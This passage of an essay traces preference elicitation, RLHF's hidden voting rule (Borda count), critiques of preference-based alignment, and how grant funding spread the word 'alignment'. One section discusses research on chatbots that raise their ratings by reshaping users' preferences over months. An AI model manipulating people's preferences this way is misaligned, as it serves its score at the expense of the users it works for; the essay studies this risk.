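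### Asking the most useful question

Clinicians have often used one "universal" set of utilities for all patients, which led them, for example, to recommend prenatal testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, objected that such advice rarely suits everyone. The tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. But their model of the decision had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask each woman about.

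Their program starts with a belief about a new patient's utilities, based on what earlier patients said. It then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the decision with the highest expected utility under its current belief.
2. It estimates how much the patient would lose, on average, by following this recommendation instead of the decision that is really best for her. If the loss is small enough, it stops.
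3. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest *value of information* and updates its belief.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, defines this value as

value of a question = sum over answers of [ P(answer) × best expected utility after it ] − best expected utility now

Suppose a patient can choose a treatment that guarantees partial recovery, or an operation with a 65% chance of full recovery and a 35% chance of no change. If full recovery is worth 1 and no change 0, the operation is worth 0.65. The program thinks this patient's utility for partial recovery is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The average is 0.6, so without asking anything it recommends the operation. It could ask whether the patient would take partial recovery over some chance of full recovery, with no change otherwise:

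| Chance of full recovery in the question | Best expected utility after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.688 | 0.038 |
| 65% | 0.725 | 0.075 |
| 80% | 0.713 | 0.063 |

Half of such patients say yes to the 65% question. Their average utility for partial recovery is 0.8, so the program switches to the treatment. The other half say no and have the operation, which has a utility of 0.65. A question about an outcome that neither option can produce has a value of 0, however uncertain the answer is. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, when utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable question lies at a point where two strategies are equally good, as 65% does here. The program therefore has few questions to check.

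They tested the program on utilities that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. It needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, or between 5.9 and 9.0 with a stricter stopping rule. The program took its answers from the records, so the test left out the mistakes people make in a real interview.

Boutilier's version allows for mistaken answers and weighs the benefit of each question against burdens such as the mental effort of answering it. It also plans several questions ahead. Suppose a travel program's best suggestion is a beach holiday worth 0.6. Skiing is worth 1 to customers who like both cold weather and exercise, and 0 to everyone else, and the program assigns an independent 50% chance to the customer liking each. Skiing is then worth 0.25 on average, rising to 0.5 after one "yes", so no single answer changes the recommendation. Asking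 both questions would change it a quarter of the time and gain 0.1 on average, but a program that looks only one question ahead would not ask the first.

Boutilier treated preference elicitation as a planning problem in which the user's utility function is hidden. The cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced to robotics in 2016 reduces to the same kind of problem.

### What bulk collection left out

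RLHF kept the idea that a choice is evidence about a hidden utility, but most of the rest disappeared. Developers usually fit one best estimate instead of keeping a belief about many possible utilities, and they collect comparisons in batches instead of stopping when further answers would no longer matter. Christiano's team used disagreement among three reward networks as a rough substitute for the value of information. As Lambert and colleagues point out, developers also often reduce rankings and scores to a chosen and a rejected response. This removes any record of how much better the chosen one was.

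Some of this was reasonable, because comparisons were cheap to collect and their individual value was much harder to estimate. Chajewska's program had only one decision to improve, whereas a chatbot has to answer millions of different prompts. But pooling the answers brought back the universal utility function that Chajewska and colleagues had objected to. They started with an estimate from other patients' answers and corrected it using each woman's own. Standard RLHF uses the pooled estimate without correcting it for each person.

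### Language models that ask the questions

A few tennis articles that someone enjoyed won't show whether they follow the professional circuit or want a better serve. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used GPT-4 to generate questions about people's preferences. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses are valid. They spent up to five minutes describing what they wanted by answering GPT-4's questions, labelling examples or writing a paragraph. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases. Its questions often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or labels did, and participants reported that answering them took less effort.

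GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions, but nothing calculated how informative they were. According to *BED-LLM* (2025), most later work on training language models to ask questions doesn't explicitly account for this either.

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, brought the calculation back. Their software helps people choose an investment portfolio, and represents what the user might care about as 200 weighted guesses. It scores possible questions of several kinds and has a language model phrase the highest-scoring one. The model also converts free text into updates to the guesses, so a remark such as "I love volatility" counts as evidence of risk tolerance. In tests with simulated investors, the software recommended better portfolios than earlier systems after the first few questions, but mixing kinds of question made later results less stable.

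GUIDE scores a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's ranking of all the portfolios, which is not quite the value of information. Finding out which of two terrible portfolios is worse reduces that uncertainty but doesn't affect the recommendation, so Chajewska's program would give such a question a value of 0. *VISTA* (2026) uses a similar measure, based on how well an answer predicts the user's other answers. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start.

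*When to Ask a Question* (2026) concentrates on the cost of asking. If a request has n features, and the model asks about k of them and guesses B of the rest wrongly, then

utility = n − k − B

With ten features, three questions and two wrong guesses, the utility is 5. If each feature has only two possible values, a sensible guess is right at least half the time. Asking about one feature therefore lowers the utility by 1 and prevents, on average, at most half a mistake on that feature, so a question is worthwhile only if the answer also helps with other guesses. This result assumes that a question lowers the utility as much as a mistake does, and the paper also tries other ratios. Avoiding a mistake justifies more questions in a medical form than in a birthday poem.

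### Costs, rewards and preferences in one procedure

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick attribute the gaps in RLHF to its intellectual history. They trace the idea of weighing outcomes by their probability to *The Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, and credit Jeremy Bentham with the claim that everything in life can be weighed. RLHF combines costs, rewards and preferences, which later fields developed from these ideas, each making assumptions that suited its own problems.

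| | What the older field assumed | What RLHF does |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A formula defines success, and a best behaviour exists | Applies the same kind of optimisation to a score learned from people |
| Reward | The same action in the same situation always earns the same reward | Treats judgements that vary with mood, wording and context as a fixed score |
| Preference | One person's consistent choices reveal that person's utilities | Fits one function to the choices of many people |

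Lambert and colleagues separate assumptions, which have some theory behind them, from "presumptions", which are habits of practice. The presumptions include the beliefs that pairwise comparisons are an adequate basis for human values and that one model can represent many users. Economists have argued for decades about whether preferences can be added up across people, and some doubt that preferences can be measured at all, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. RLHF's developers mostly went ahead without settling these questions.

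Joining the three is not a mathematical mistake, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers one consistent person, not the pooled answers of 40 contractors. Lambert and colleagues offer a history of ideas and a list of questions for developers, but don't measure how much harm each presumption does. A more exact result exists for pooling many people's answers.

### Five voters and one reward model

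In social choice theory, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when RLHF trains a reward model on pooled comparisons that don't identify who made them, the model ranks the options by their *Borda count*. In an election with three candidates, this rule gives a candidate 2 points for each voter who ranks it first, 1 for each who ranks it second and 0 for each who ranks it last.

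Suppose three voters rank A first, then B, then C, and two rank B first, then C, then A. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin. B beats C unanimously.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda points | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Utility in the fitted Bradley–Terry model | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A wins by majority and B wins by Borda count. The fitted model predicts that a voter will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of the voters prefer A. At the best fit, each option's predicted chances of beating the others must add up to the same total as its actual chances. A's predicted chances are 42% against B and 78% against C, and its actual chances are 60% against each, so both total 120%. B's actual chances are 40% against A and 100% against C, which total 140%, so B gets the higher utility. If voters had compared only A and B, A would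 have won. Including C changes the winner even though C is nobody's first choice, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when these assumptions fail. Real reward models score responses by features they share, so they can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Developers also often take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. This preprocessing step changes the voting rule to Copeland, which counts majority contests won, so A wins instead.

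Paraphrases can also decide which response wins, because a language model tends to write the same answer in several ways and the Borda count is sensitive to copies. If there were four versions of B that the voters liked equally, A would win 60% of its contests on average and each version of B 58%. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to responses that have many near neighbours, but someone has to define when two responses are near.

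B may still be the right answer, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five voters rank A last. The Borda count favours such compromises, and its critics complain that it favours bland ones. The objection to RLHF is that its developers adopted a voting rule without deliberately choosing it.

Another voting rule would not always help. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to need information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 by seeing the information and 20% each gain 10, it is worth 1.2 per user on average, but it loses the comparison 80 to 20 under both Borda and majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it is generally impossible to tell from comparisons alone which option has the higher average utility.

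The problem of combining preferences has led back to elicitation, where better questions might help. With only one answer per rater, indifferent raters look the same as two opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each rater are enough, under certain conditions, to recover how preferences are distributed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. Their most successful version, which judged each reply by the low end of its range, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, compared with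 68% for the ordinary model.

The Borda count also rewards insincere voting. If A's three supporters pretend to like B least, the scores become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who care about how a chatbot discusses politics might.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should make such choices deliberately. The paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and its twelve authors include Stuart Russell, Nathan Lambert and specialists in voting. They suggest drawing on research about citizens' assemblies to decide who gives feedback, and on preference elicitation to decide what to ask. Computer scientists, many of them in the AI community, had held a regular workshop on social choice since 2006, but Conitzer and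 colleagues found little work connecting the subject to the alignment of modern AI systems.

### Are preferences the right target?

A better voting rule is still a way of satisfying preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that this should be the aim. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four claims:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
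- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too.
- Aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

They dispute all four. They argue, among other things, that people can't always put their values on a single scale. Someone might be torn between a job abroad and staying near a sick parent. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra £100 in salary would make the job the better choice. It probably wouldn't, so the options are neither equal nor clearly ranked. A rater forced to choose will still do so, and training then uses that choice as evidence about a number that doesn't exist. Comparisons also omit the raters' reasons. If one rater chooses a reply for its honesty and another chooses it for its kindness, the data look the same.

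Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, might refuse to help its user deceive a friend, however much the user wants the help. They accept that learning a reward can work in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their goals off against each other, so their objection to it is much weaker for a robot arm or a heating controller than for a chatbot.

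RLHF also relies less on raters' own preferences than its mathematics suggests. The InstructGPT contractors followed OpenAI's instructions, so their ratings partly reflected the company's standards, not only their own wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training wrongly treats a judgement about one standard as an overall preference. If they are right, developers could keep much of their data but interpret it differently.

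A more serious difficulty is that people also disagree about standards. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model judges responses by a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing the list already involves combining different people's views, and that someone still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people with very different goals can often agree on rules for a particular system. This is plausible for a library's help desk but harder to believe for a general assistant with a billion users. Their paper offers a research agenda but no procedure for reaching agreement.

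### Preferences that depend on the question

Decades ago, decision researchers such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a different problem. They argued that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, and that the form of the question helps shape it. For example, many people choose a 90% chance of £10 over a 10% chance of £90 but ask a higher price for the second gamble, so their choices and prices give opposite rankings. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

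Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply this research to AI systems that talk to the same people for months. If a chatbot's ratings go up, it may have learned what its users want or changed what they want. Kanwal and Tran model this as a control problem. The state includes the world and the person's beliefs and preferences, all of which the AI can change through its actions and the way it presents options. They propose limiting these changes, for example by capping how far the system sets a person's short-term wants against their long-term commitments, or how much regret the person later feels.

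In Boutilier's planning problem, the user's utility function never changes, and questions reveal it without affecting it. Kanwal and Tran drop both assumptions. Chajewska and colleagues had already suggested modelling how preferences change over time, but called the idea philosophically controversial.

The controversy is about whether the preferences from before the change or those from after it should count. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule that Micah Carroll and colleagues considered, which allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. This rule always allows doing nothing, but in practice it may allow very little else. Kanwal and Tran, who present their model as a sketch, set less strict limits, but someone has to decide how much conflict or regret is acceptable.

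Studies that Kanwal and Tran cite found that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, so the older research does not show that all preferences are this fragile. The wording of a question might change which of two similar summaries a rater picks, but probably not whether a patient wants to survive. Answers are most reliable when a question is far from the point where the patient would be indifferent, as the questions in Chajewska's program usually were. Methods that look for comparisons close to 50–50, as one of El Hasnaouy's does, may collect the answers that are easiest to sway.

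### Rediscovery and new applications

Preference elicitation kept its name. Boutilier's *Research Papers available online* lists a 2024 paper called "Model-Free Preference Elicitation". Researchers who study recommendations also continued to use the value of information, which *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) credits to Chajewska and colleagues and to earlier work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how language models reason about preferences, cites Chajewska's paper and Boutilier's.

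The language-model work mostly extends the earlier work by applying the same calculation to conversations that the old programs could not interpret. Some of it also gives old problems a new label. Tiwari and colleagues present measuring preferences as a challenge for AI alignment, but helping one investor pick a portfolio is a problem Chajewska and colleagues would have recognised in 2000.

The Borda result is closer to a rediscovery. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered the equation, as did Ford, and others restated it later. Siththaranjan and colleagues connected the result to RLHF and to information missing from the data, which gave AI developers a reason to care about it.

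Alignment gives social choice theorists a new application and some new mathematics. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give endless different replies, and developers must predict people's views on nearly all of them from a small sample. Alignment researchers, in turn, took the question of which voting rule to use from social choice. One method that has followed, Nash learning from human feedback, does not give each reply a single score. It looks for a policy whose replies people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery and have studied it for decades. Machine learning researchers had also found it earlier, in work on bandit problems, and named it the von Neumann winner.

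## Did funding follow the vocabulary?

Researchers tend to describe their work in words that funders will recognise, so "alignment" may have spread into older fields partly because funders paid for alignment work. Russell and MIRI were using the word by the end of 2014, before the first large set of grants in 2015. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it is harder to tell whether the vocabulary or the funding came first, because funders and applicants were reacting to the same events.

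### The first 37 grants

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Nearly 300 applicants competed in the first round. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) announced 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7 million, part of it from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. A centre for AI strategy at Oxford under Nick Bostrom was to get $1.5 million, and most of the other grants were much smaller.

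The winners described their projects in very different terms. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted mobile service robots to explain their choices to the people around them. In the abstract, Veloso placed this work in a tradition that includes automated theorem provers, and described the aim as robots that people can accept and trust. The word "alignment" doesn't appear in that abstract or in André Platzer's. Platzer had built a tool for proving that car and aircraft controllers are safe, and had already used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The new proposal was to extend the tool to machines that contain more AI.

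Owain Evans at Oxford came closest to the older work on preferences. Evans objected that the models economists and AI researchers use to infer preferences from choices assume people choose optimally. Someone who procrastinates may care a great deal about the task they are putting off. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for such failings, and planned to check their results against people's own accounts of what they prefer. An economist would have recognised this much of the project, but Evans also asked whether a machine could learn all of human values this way, which was a question from AI safety.

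Two projects drew on the study of collective decisions. Vincent Conitzer, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper on social choice and alignment, proposed to combine game theory and social choice theory with surveys of people's moral judgements, so that a machine could consider things like promises and privacy. Francesca Rossi planned to build ethical principles into groups of people and machines that decide together. Rossi's tools included the CP-net, a compact notation for preferences that Craig Boutilier had helped invent. Rossi used "aligned" once, as an ordinary adjective. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote about "the AI alignment problem" and proposed better toy models of corrigible agents.

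Applicants could therefore win money in 2015 without calling their work alignment. The programme asked for robust and beneficial AI, and a roboticist or verification specialist could meet that description with a fairly modest change in their research.

Stuart Russell's project did have the phrase in its title, "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". It received $342,727 (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*), compared with $200,000 for Veloso (Kumar, *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso*) and $227,212 for Evans (Kumar, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). Russell promised a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning, and the group delivered it a year later as CIRL. Kumar lists two other papers under the grant. One found that a robot works better with a person if it infers the person's goal, which HRI researchers had been studying as intent inference. The other was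 about a general planning method. The value alignment grant therefore paid for familiar kinds of HRI and AI research as well as a new theory.

Two other winners later shaped RLHF. Paul Christiano proposed to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done, and two years later he was the lead author of the Atari paper. Some software writes programs from a user's examples, and Long Ouyang wanted it to treat those examples as deliberate hints, much as the robot in ChefWorld does. Ouyang later became the lead author of the InstructGPT paper. The grants may have helped keep both of them working on what people want from machines, but neither proposed learning rewards from comparisons.

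### What the funder thought it had bought

Open Philanthropy had contributed $1,186,000 to the programme because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, though it expected that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere. When it reviewed the programme a year and a half after the projects began, it considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It named nine others as promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, who seemed somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. The staff had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

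The experience made them somewhat more concerned about relabelling, where proposals "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. They didn't say which projects had prompted this concern, or how many.

The size of the grants gave researchers a reason to do that. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. A professor can use a sum like that to support a student already working on something related, but it is too small to change what a whole laboratory works on.

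The programme may have had more influence through other funders. An official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of America's university research, contacted Russell partly because of an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. Russell then argued that an NSF call for proposals should include wording similar to the institute's. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell had more influence on government calls for proposals than it had thought.

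### A centre at Berkeley

In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant, $5,555,550 over five years, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. The other investigators and collaborators were:

- Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who worked on robots at Berkeley
- Tom Griffiths, a Berkeley psychologist
- Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern, computer scientists at Cornell
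- Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja, computer scientists at Michigan

Value alignment was first on the list of possible topics, and might be achieved through, for example, inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video. The centre might also study objectives that depend on loosely defined terms such as "health", the effects of people's inconsistency and limited ability to reason, and trade-offs between people. The last two had long histories in psychology and social choice theory.

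The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had some funding, including about $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. But Open Philanthropy understood that most of this money already had a use and that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding. It is therefore fairly clear that the grant made the centre possible, but less clear that it changed what the investigators studied, since Russell, Abbeel and Dragan had already written the CIRL paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

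A year later the same funder, Open Philanthropy, tried to bring in more roboticists. *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) lists among the grant's aims encouraging "top researchers to work on AI alignment and safety issues" and helping younger researchers enter the field. Sergey Levine and Dragan received $1,450,016 over four years, or about $360,000 a year, which could pay for more than part of a student's time. Each would spend about a fifth of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students, and they planned to study how a badly specified objective makes a robot misbehave. The funder also lists a separate gift of $775,000 to Dragan's laboratory. Levine is the better test of whether money attracts newcomers, because Dragan was already working on value alignment.

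Older grants also funded some of the early research. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge three funders for the 2017 ChefWorld paper: the new Berkeley centre; the US Office of Naval Research, through a project called "Embedded Humans"; and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, through one called "Implicit Communication". The Navy's award number contains a 13, for the 2013 fiscal year, so that project began before "value alignment" caught on. "Implicit Communication" also fits how the person in ChefWorld lets the robot know the recipe. The military offices had funded HRI research described in HRI's own terms, and the researchers published part of it as value alignment.

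### Stepping stones to general intelligence

In 2018, the Future of Life Institute narrowed its second round of grants to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* required applicants to address AGI directly or explain why their work was "a necessary stepping stone" towards safe AGI. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten winners, who shared $2 million.

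Several grantees brought methods they already had. Peter Stone, one of TAMER's two creators, received $200,000 for a project that included a variant called M-TAMER. According to the abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, people would give an agent negative feedback when it did something morally bad, so that it developed an "inner-conscience". M-TAMER extends TAMER by applying the same type of feedback to moral behavior, although calling the result a conscience implies much more than TAMER had shown.

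Dorsa Sadigh received $250,000 to learn the preferences of a mixed group of people by asking them to compare behaviours. The abstract discusses robot arms and self-driving cars and mentions neither alignment nor AGI. But in a statement that Conn quotes, Sadigh says the work can help build "algorithms for AGIs that can safely and reliably interact" with people. Sadigh had been learning rewards from comparisons since Berkeley, so the link to AGI looks like a response to the call.

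Stefano Ermon's two grants differ in the problem they address as well as in their titles. In 2015 Ermon proposed methods with guarantees for reasoning about probabilities, and the abstract doesn't mention values. The 2018 project, "Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning", received $100,000. The problem had changed from whether a calculation is accurate to what several interacting people want. Inverse reinforcement learning was 18 years old by then, but the project was to apply it to settings with many agents, which researchers had explored much less.

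### Safety without the word "alignment"

The National Science Foundation's largest programme in this area, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), began soon after ChatGPT's release. The agency ran it with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures, and planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million.

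Applicants had to do the following:

- describe the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it
- state in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, either mathematically or in terms of tests
- explain why this kind of safety is critical for the system
- list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe
- supply techniques for establishing how far the system has the required properties
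- check those techniques in rigorous simulations, prototypes and actual systems

These are normal requirements for a control theorist. A safety filter already comes with a definition of failure and a list of conditions under which it works. The programme description doesn't use the word "alignment", but one of its examples of undesirable behaviour, "competently achieving unintended objectives", describes the alignment problem.

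NSF also excluded proposals that didn't focus on safety and proposals that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate. These rules make it harder to win funding by adding a paragraph about safety to an existing project. They don't stop researchers who have always studied safety from continuing as before, and presumably weren't meant to.

The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists the 11 projects in the first round, whose grants averaged about $1 million. Eight deal with autonomous machines, power grids or reinforcement learning. A Princeton project, for example, would build a safety filter for self-driving cars and home robots. A team from Illinois and South Carolina planned a "Data-enabled Simplex". Simplex is a 1990s design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more complicated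 one gets into trouble.

Only two of the 11 summaries are specifically about generative AI. One of these, for a project at UCLA and Illinois, is the only summary that mentions aligning AI with human values. It lists this as a benefit, between preventing bias and building public trust.

Language models did affect how people explained the work. Mallon's (2023) article about one of the University of Pennsylvania's projects, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, begins with ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Adobe's Firefly. The project concerns a four-legged search-and-rescue robot, which resembles a chatbot in that it learns and can fail unexpectedly. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas wanted to work out which data teach a robot the most about safety. Hours of walking on flat ground are less useful than one slip on a patch of oil. Their robot would recognise situations outside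 its training, collect data there when it was safe enough, and feed it into the next design.

### Award titles since 2024

More recent NSF awards use the newer words, including some from programmes with no special connection to AI safety. Several are CAREER awards, which NSF gives to junior professors. These professors have few earlier grants to compare, so their previous research is often a better guide to what changed.

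Yorie Nakahira, a control theorist at Carnegie Mellon, has a $500,000 National Science Foundation (NSF) grant from July 2025 to June 2030 for *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*. Nakahira lists "human alignment" beside performance and safety as a goal for controllers. The project includes estimating risks when the controller can't observe everything and inferring, from limited feedback, which risks people perceive. Another NSF project, CPS-VO's *Risk-Aware Planning and Control for Safety-Critical Human-CPS*, also covers people's awareness of risk and machines that plan around them. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines.) Its title uses control theory's older vocabulary and would fit much of Nakahira's proposal.

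The brackets in "(mis)alignment" refer to "deliberate misalignment", a more unusual idea that the National Science Foundation abstract contrasts with alignment. If a self-driving car always brakes for drivers who cut in, they will learn to cut in more often. Nakahira warns that controllers which ignore this kind of adaptation can encourage aggressive behaviour. A car that sometimes doesn't give way is misaligned with the driver beside it, but it may make the road safer. Game theorists have long studied repeated encounters like this, so the mathematics isn't new, but the alignment vocabulary lets Nakahira connect the question to what people want from a controller.

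Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst has $599,969 from the National Science Foundation for *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, a three-year project from September 2025. Niekum argues that RLHF relies on strong assumptions about what people's preferences mean. The project closely follows Knox's 2022 paper, which Niekum co-wrote, on whether people judge by reward or regret. The question is nearly the same, but the title now refers to "AI alignment" instead of "learning reward functions", and the abstract now starts with language models that fail to follow instructions.

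Yu Wang's project uses the term "RLHF" but not "alignment". The project's $659,317 National Science Foundation award is titled *Assured Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Robotaxis, drones and service robots would learn individual users' preferences from simple choices and rankings, which is much the same as what the original PbRL researchers wanted. Wang's additions, mostly from outside PbRL, would turn feedback into rewards written in formal logic, keep the systems within time-dependent safety constraints, and protect the feedback from spying and sabotage. The University of Florida's *Dr. Yu Wang* lists Wang's research areas as assured autonomy, cyber-physical systems, machine learning and formal methods. Wang has therefore brought RLHF into an established line of work and extended both. The University of Florida's *Yu Wang's Vision for Safer, More Human-Centered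 Autonomous Systems* (2026) confirms the award.

A search of titles for "align" would miss Andrea Bajcsy's award, which Lindahl (2025) lists as "Formalizing Open World Safety for Interactive Robots". The description matches National Science Foundation award 2441014, worth up to $650,000, whose abstract describes a proposed framework "to align a robot's understanding of safety" with people's. Safe control represents danger as a set of states to avoid, such as every position within 10 centimetres of a wall. It is much harder to write down the states in which a robot is about to spill hot coffee or has misunderstood a strip of caution tape. Bajcsy wants robots to learn such sets from data and from what people tell them. Here "align" refers to extending safe control so that people help define the danger.

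"Alignment" can also be a minor addition to a project's description. In the National Science Foundation's *Efficient Human-in-the-loop Learning for Human-centric Cyber-Physical Systems*, a person watches a learning system, takes over when it becomes unsafe and shows it the right action. The abstract lists three benefits: safety, efficient learning and "AI alignment". Human-gated DAgger had used the same kind of intervention in 2019.

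| Start or award year | Project | "Align" in the title, in any form? | In the abstract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Veloso, robots that explain themselves | No | No |
| 2015 | Evans, inferring human values | No | No |
| 2015 | Russell, value alignment | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 | Sadigh, learning from mixed groups | No | No |
| 2018 | Ermon, many-agent inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Human-in-the-loop cyber-physical systems | No | Yes |
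| 2025 | Bajcsy, open-world robot safety | No | Yes |
| 2025 | Nakahira, (mis)alignment in control | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | Niekum, the meaning of preferences | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 | Wang, RLHF for cyber-physical systems | No | No |

These ten projects show that control theorists can now use the word in an ordinary National Science Foundation application, but don't have to. *Characterizing the Safety Landscape*, a $652,065 CAREER award for robots and cars that move safely around people, refers only to safety, navigation and control in its title. The ten are a small selection from thousands of awards, so they can't show how common the word has become.

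Britain has funded programmes with and without "alignment" in their names. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million, to develop AI whose safety can be proved against a mathematical model of the world, which is close to what control theorists already do. The government's AI Security Institute announced its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and invited researchers from other disciplines to apply.

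### Money, new titles or language models?

New money may have drawn researchers to new questions. Researchers may also have put new titles on old work, or language models may have changed the interests of both funders and researchers. The first two rounds of grants came before GPT-2, so language models can't explain them. For those years, the best-supported account is that a few people introduced the vocabulary, persuaded donors, and used the money to build a group at Berkeley. Relabelling was probably more common among the small grants, where applicants had the least reason to change what they studied.

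Language models explain the alignment vocabulary in National Science Foundation (NSF) awards since 2024 better than dedicated alignment money does. Nakahira's award came through NSF's control systems programme and Niekum's through Robust Intelligence, a general AI programme. Researchers who study voting changed their vocabulary in a similar way. The NSF award *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment* supports Paul Gölz's work at Cornell, which uses social choice theory to measure how much RLHF loses by learning only from comparisons.

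There is also direct evidence that the word could spread without new grants. Two NSF records for the paper *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* list five awards in total. The first two digits of an NSF award number give the fiscal year in which the agency received the proposal. These five numbers begin with 19, 20, 21 or 22, so the researchers had applied for all the awards before ChatGPT came out, and they moved to alignment using money they already had.

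Measuring the effect of the grants would require following the applicants who narrowly missed them. About eight of the 37 projects in 2015 were below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy added its share, and six of these went fairly well. If similar applicants who got nothing took up the same questions anyway, the grants changed little. But Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals. Award sizes can't fill that gap. NSF's programmes largely fix them, so any advantage from using the word "alignment" would show up in how often applicants succeed.

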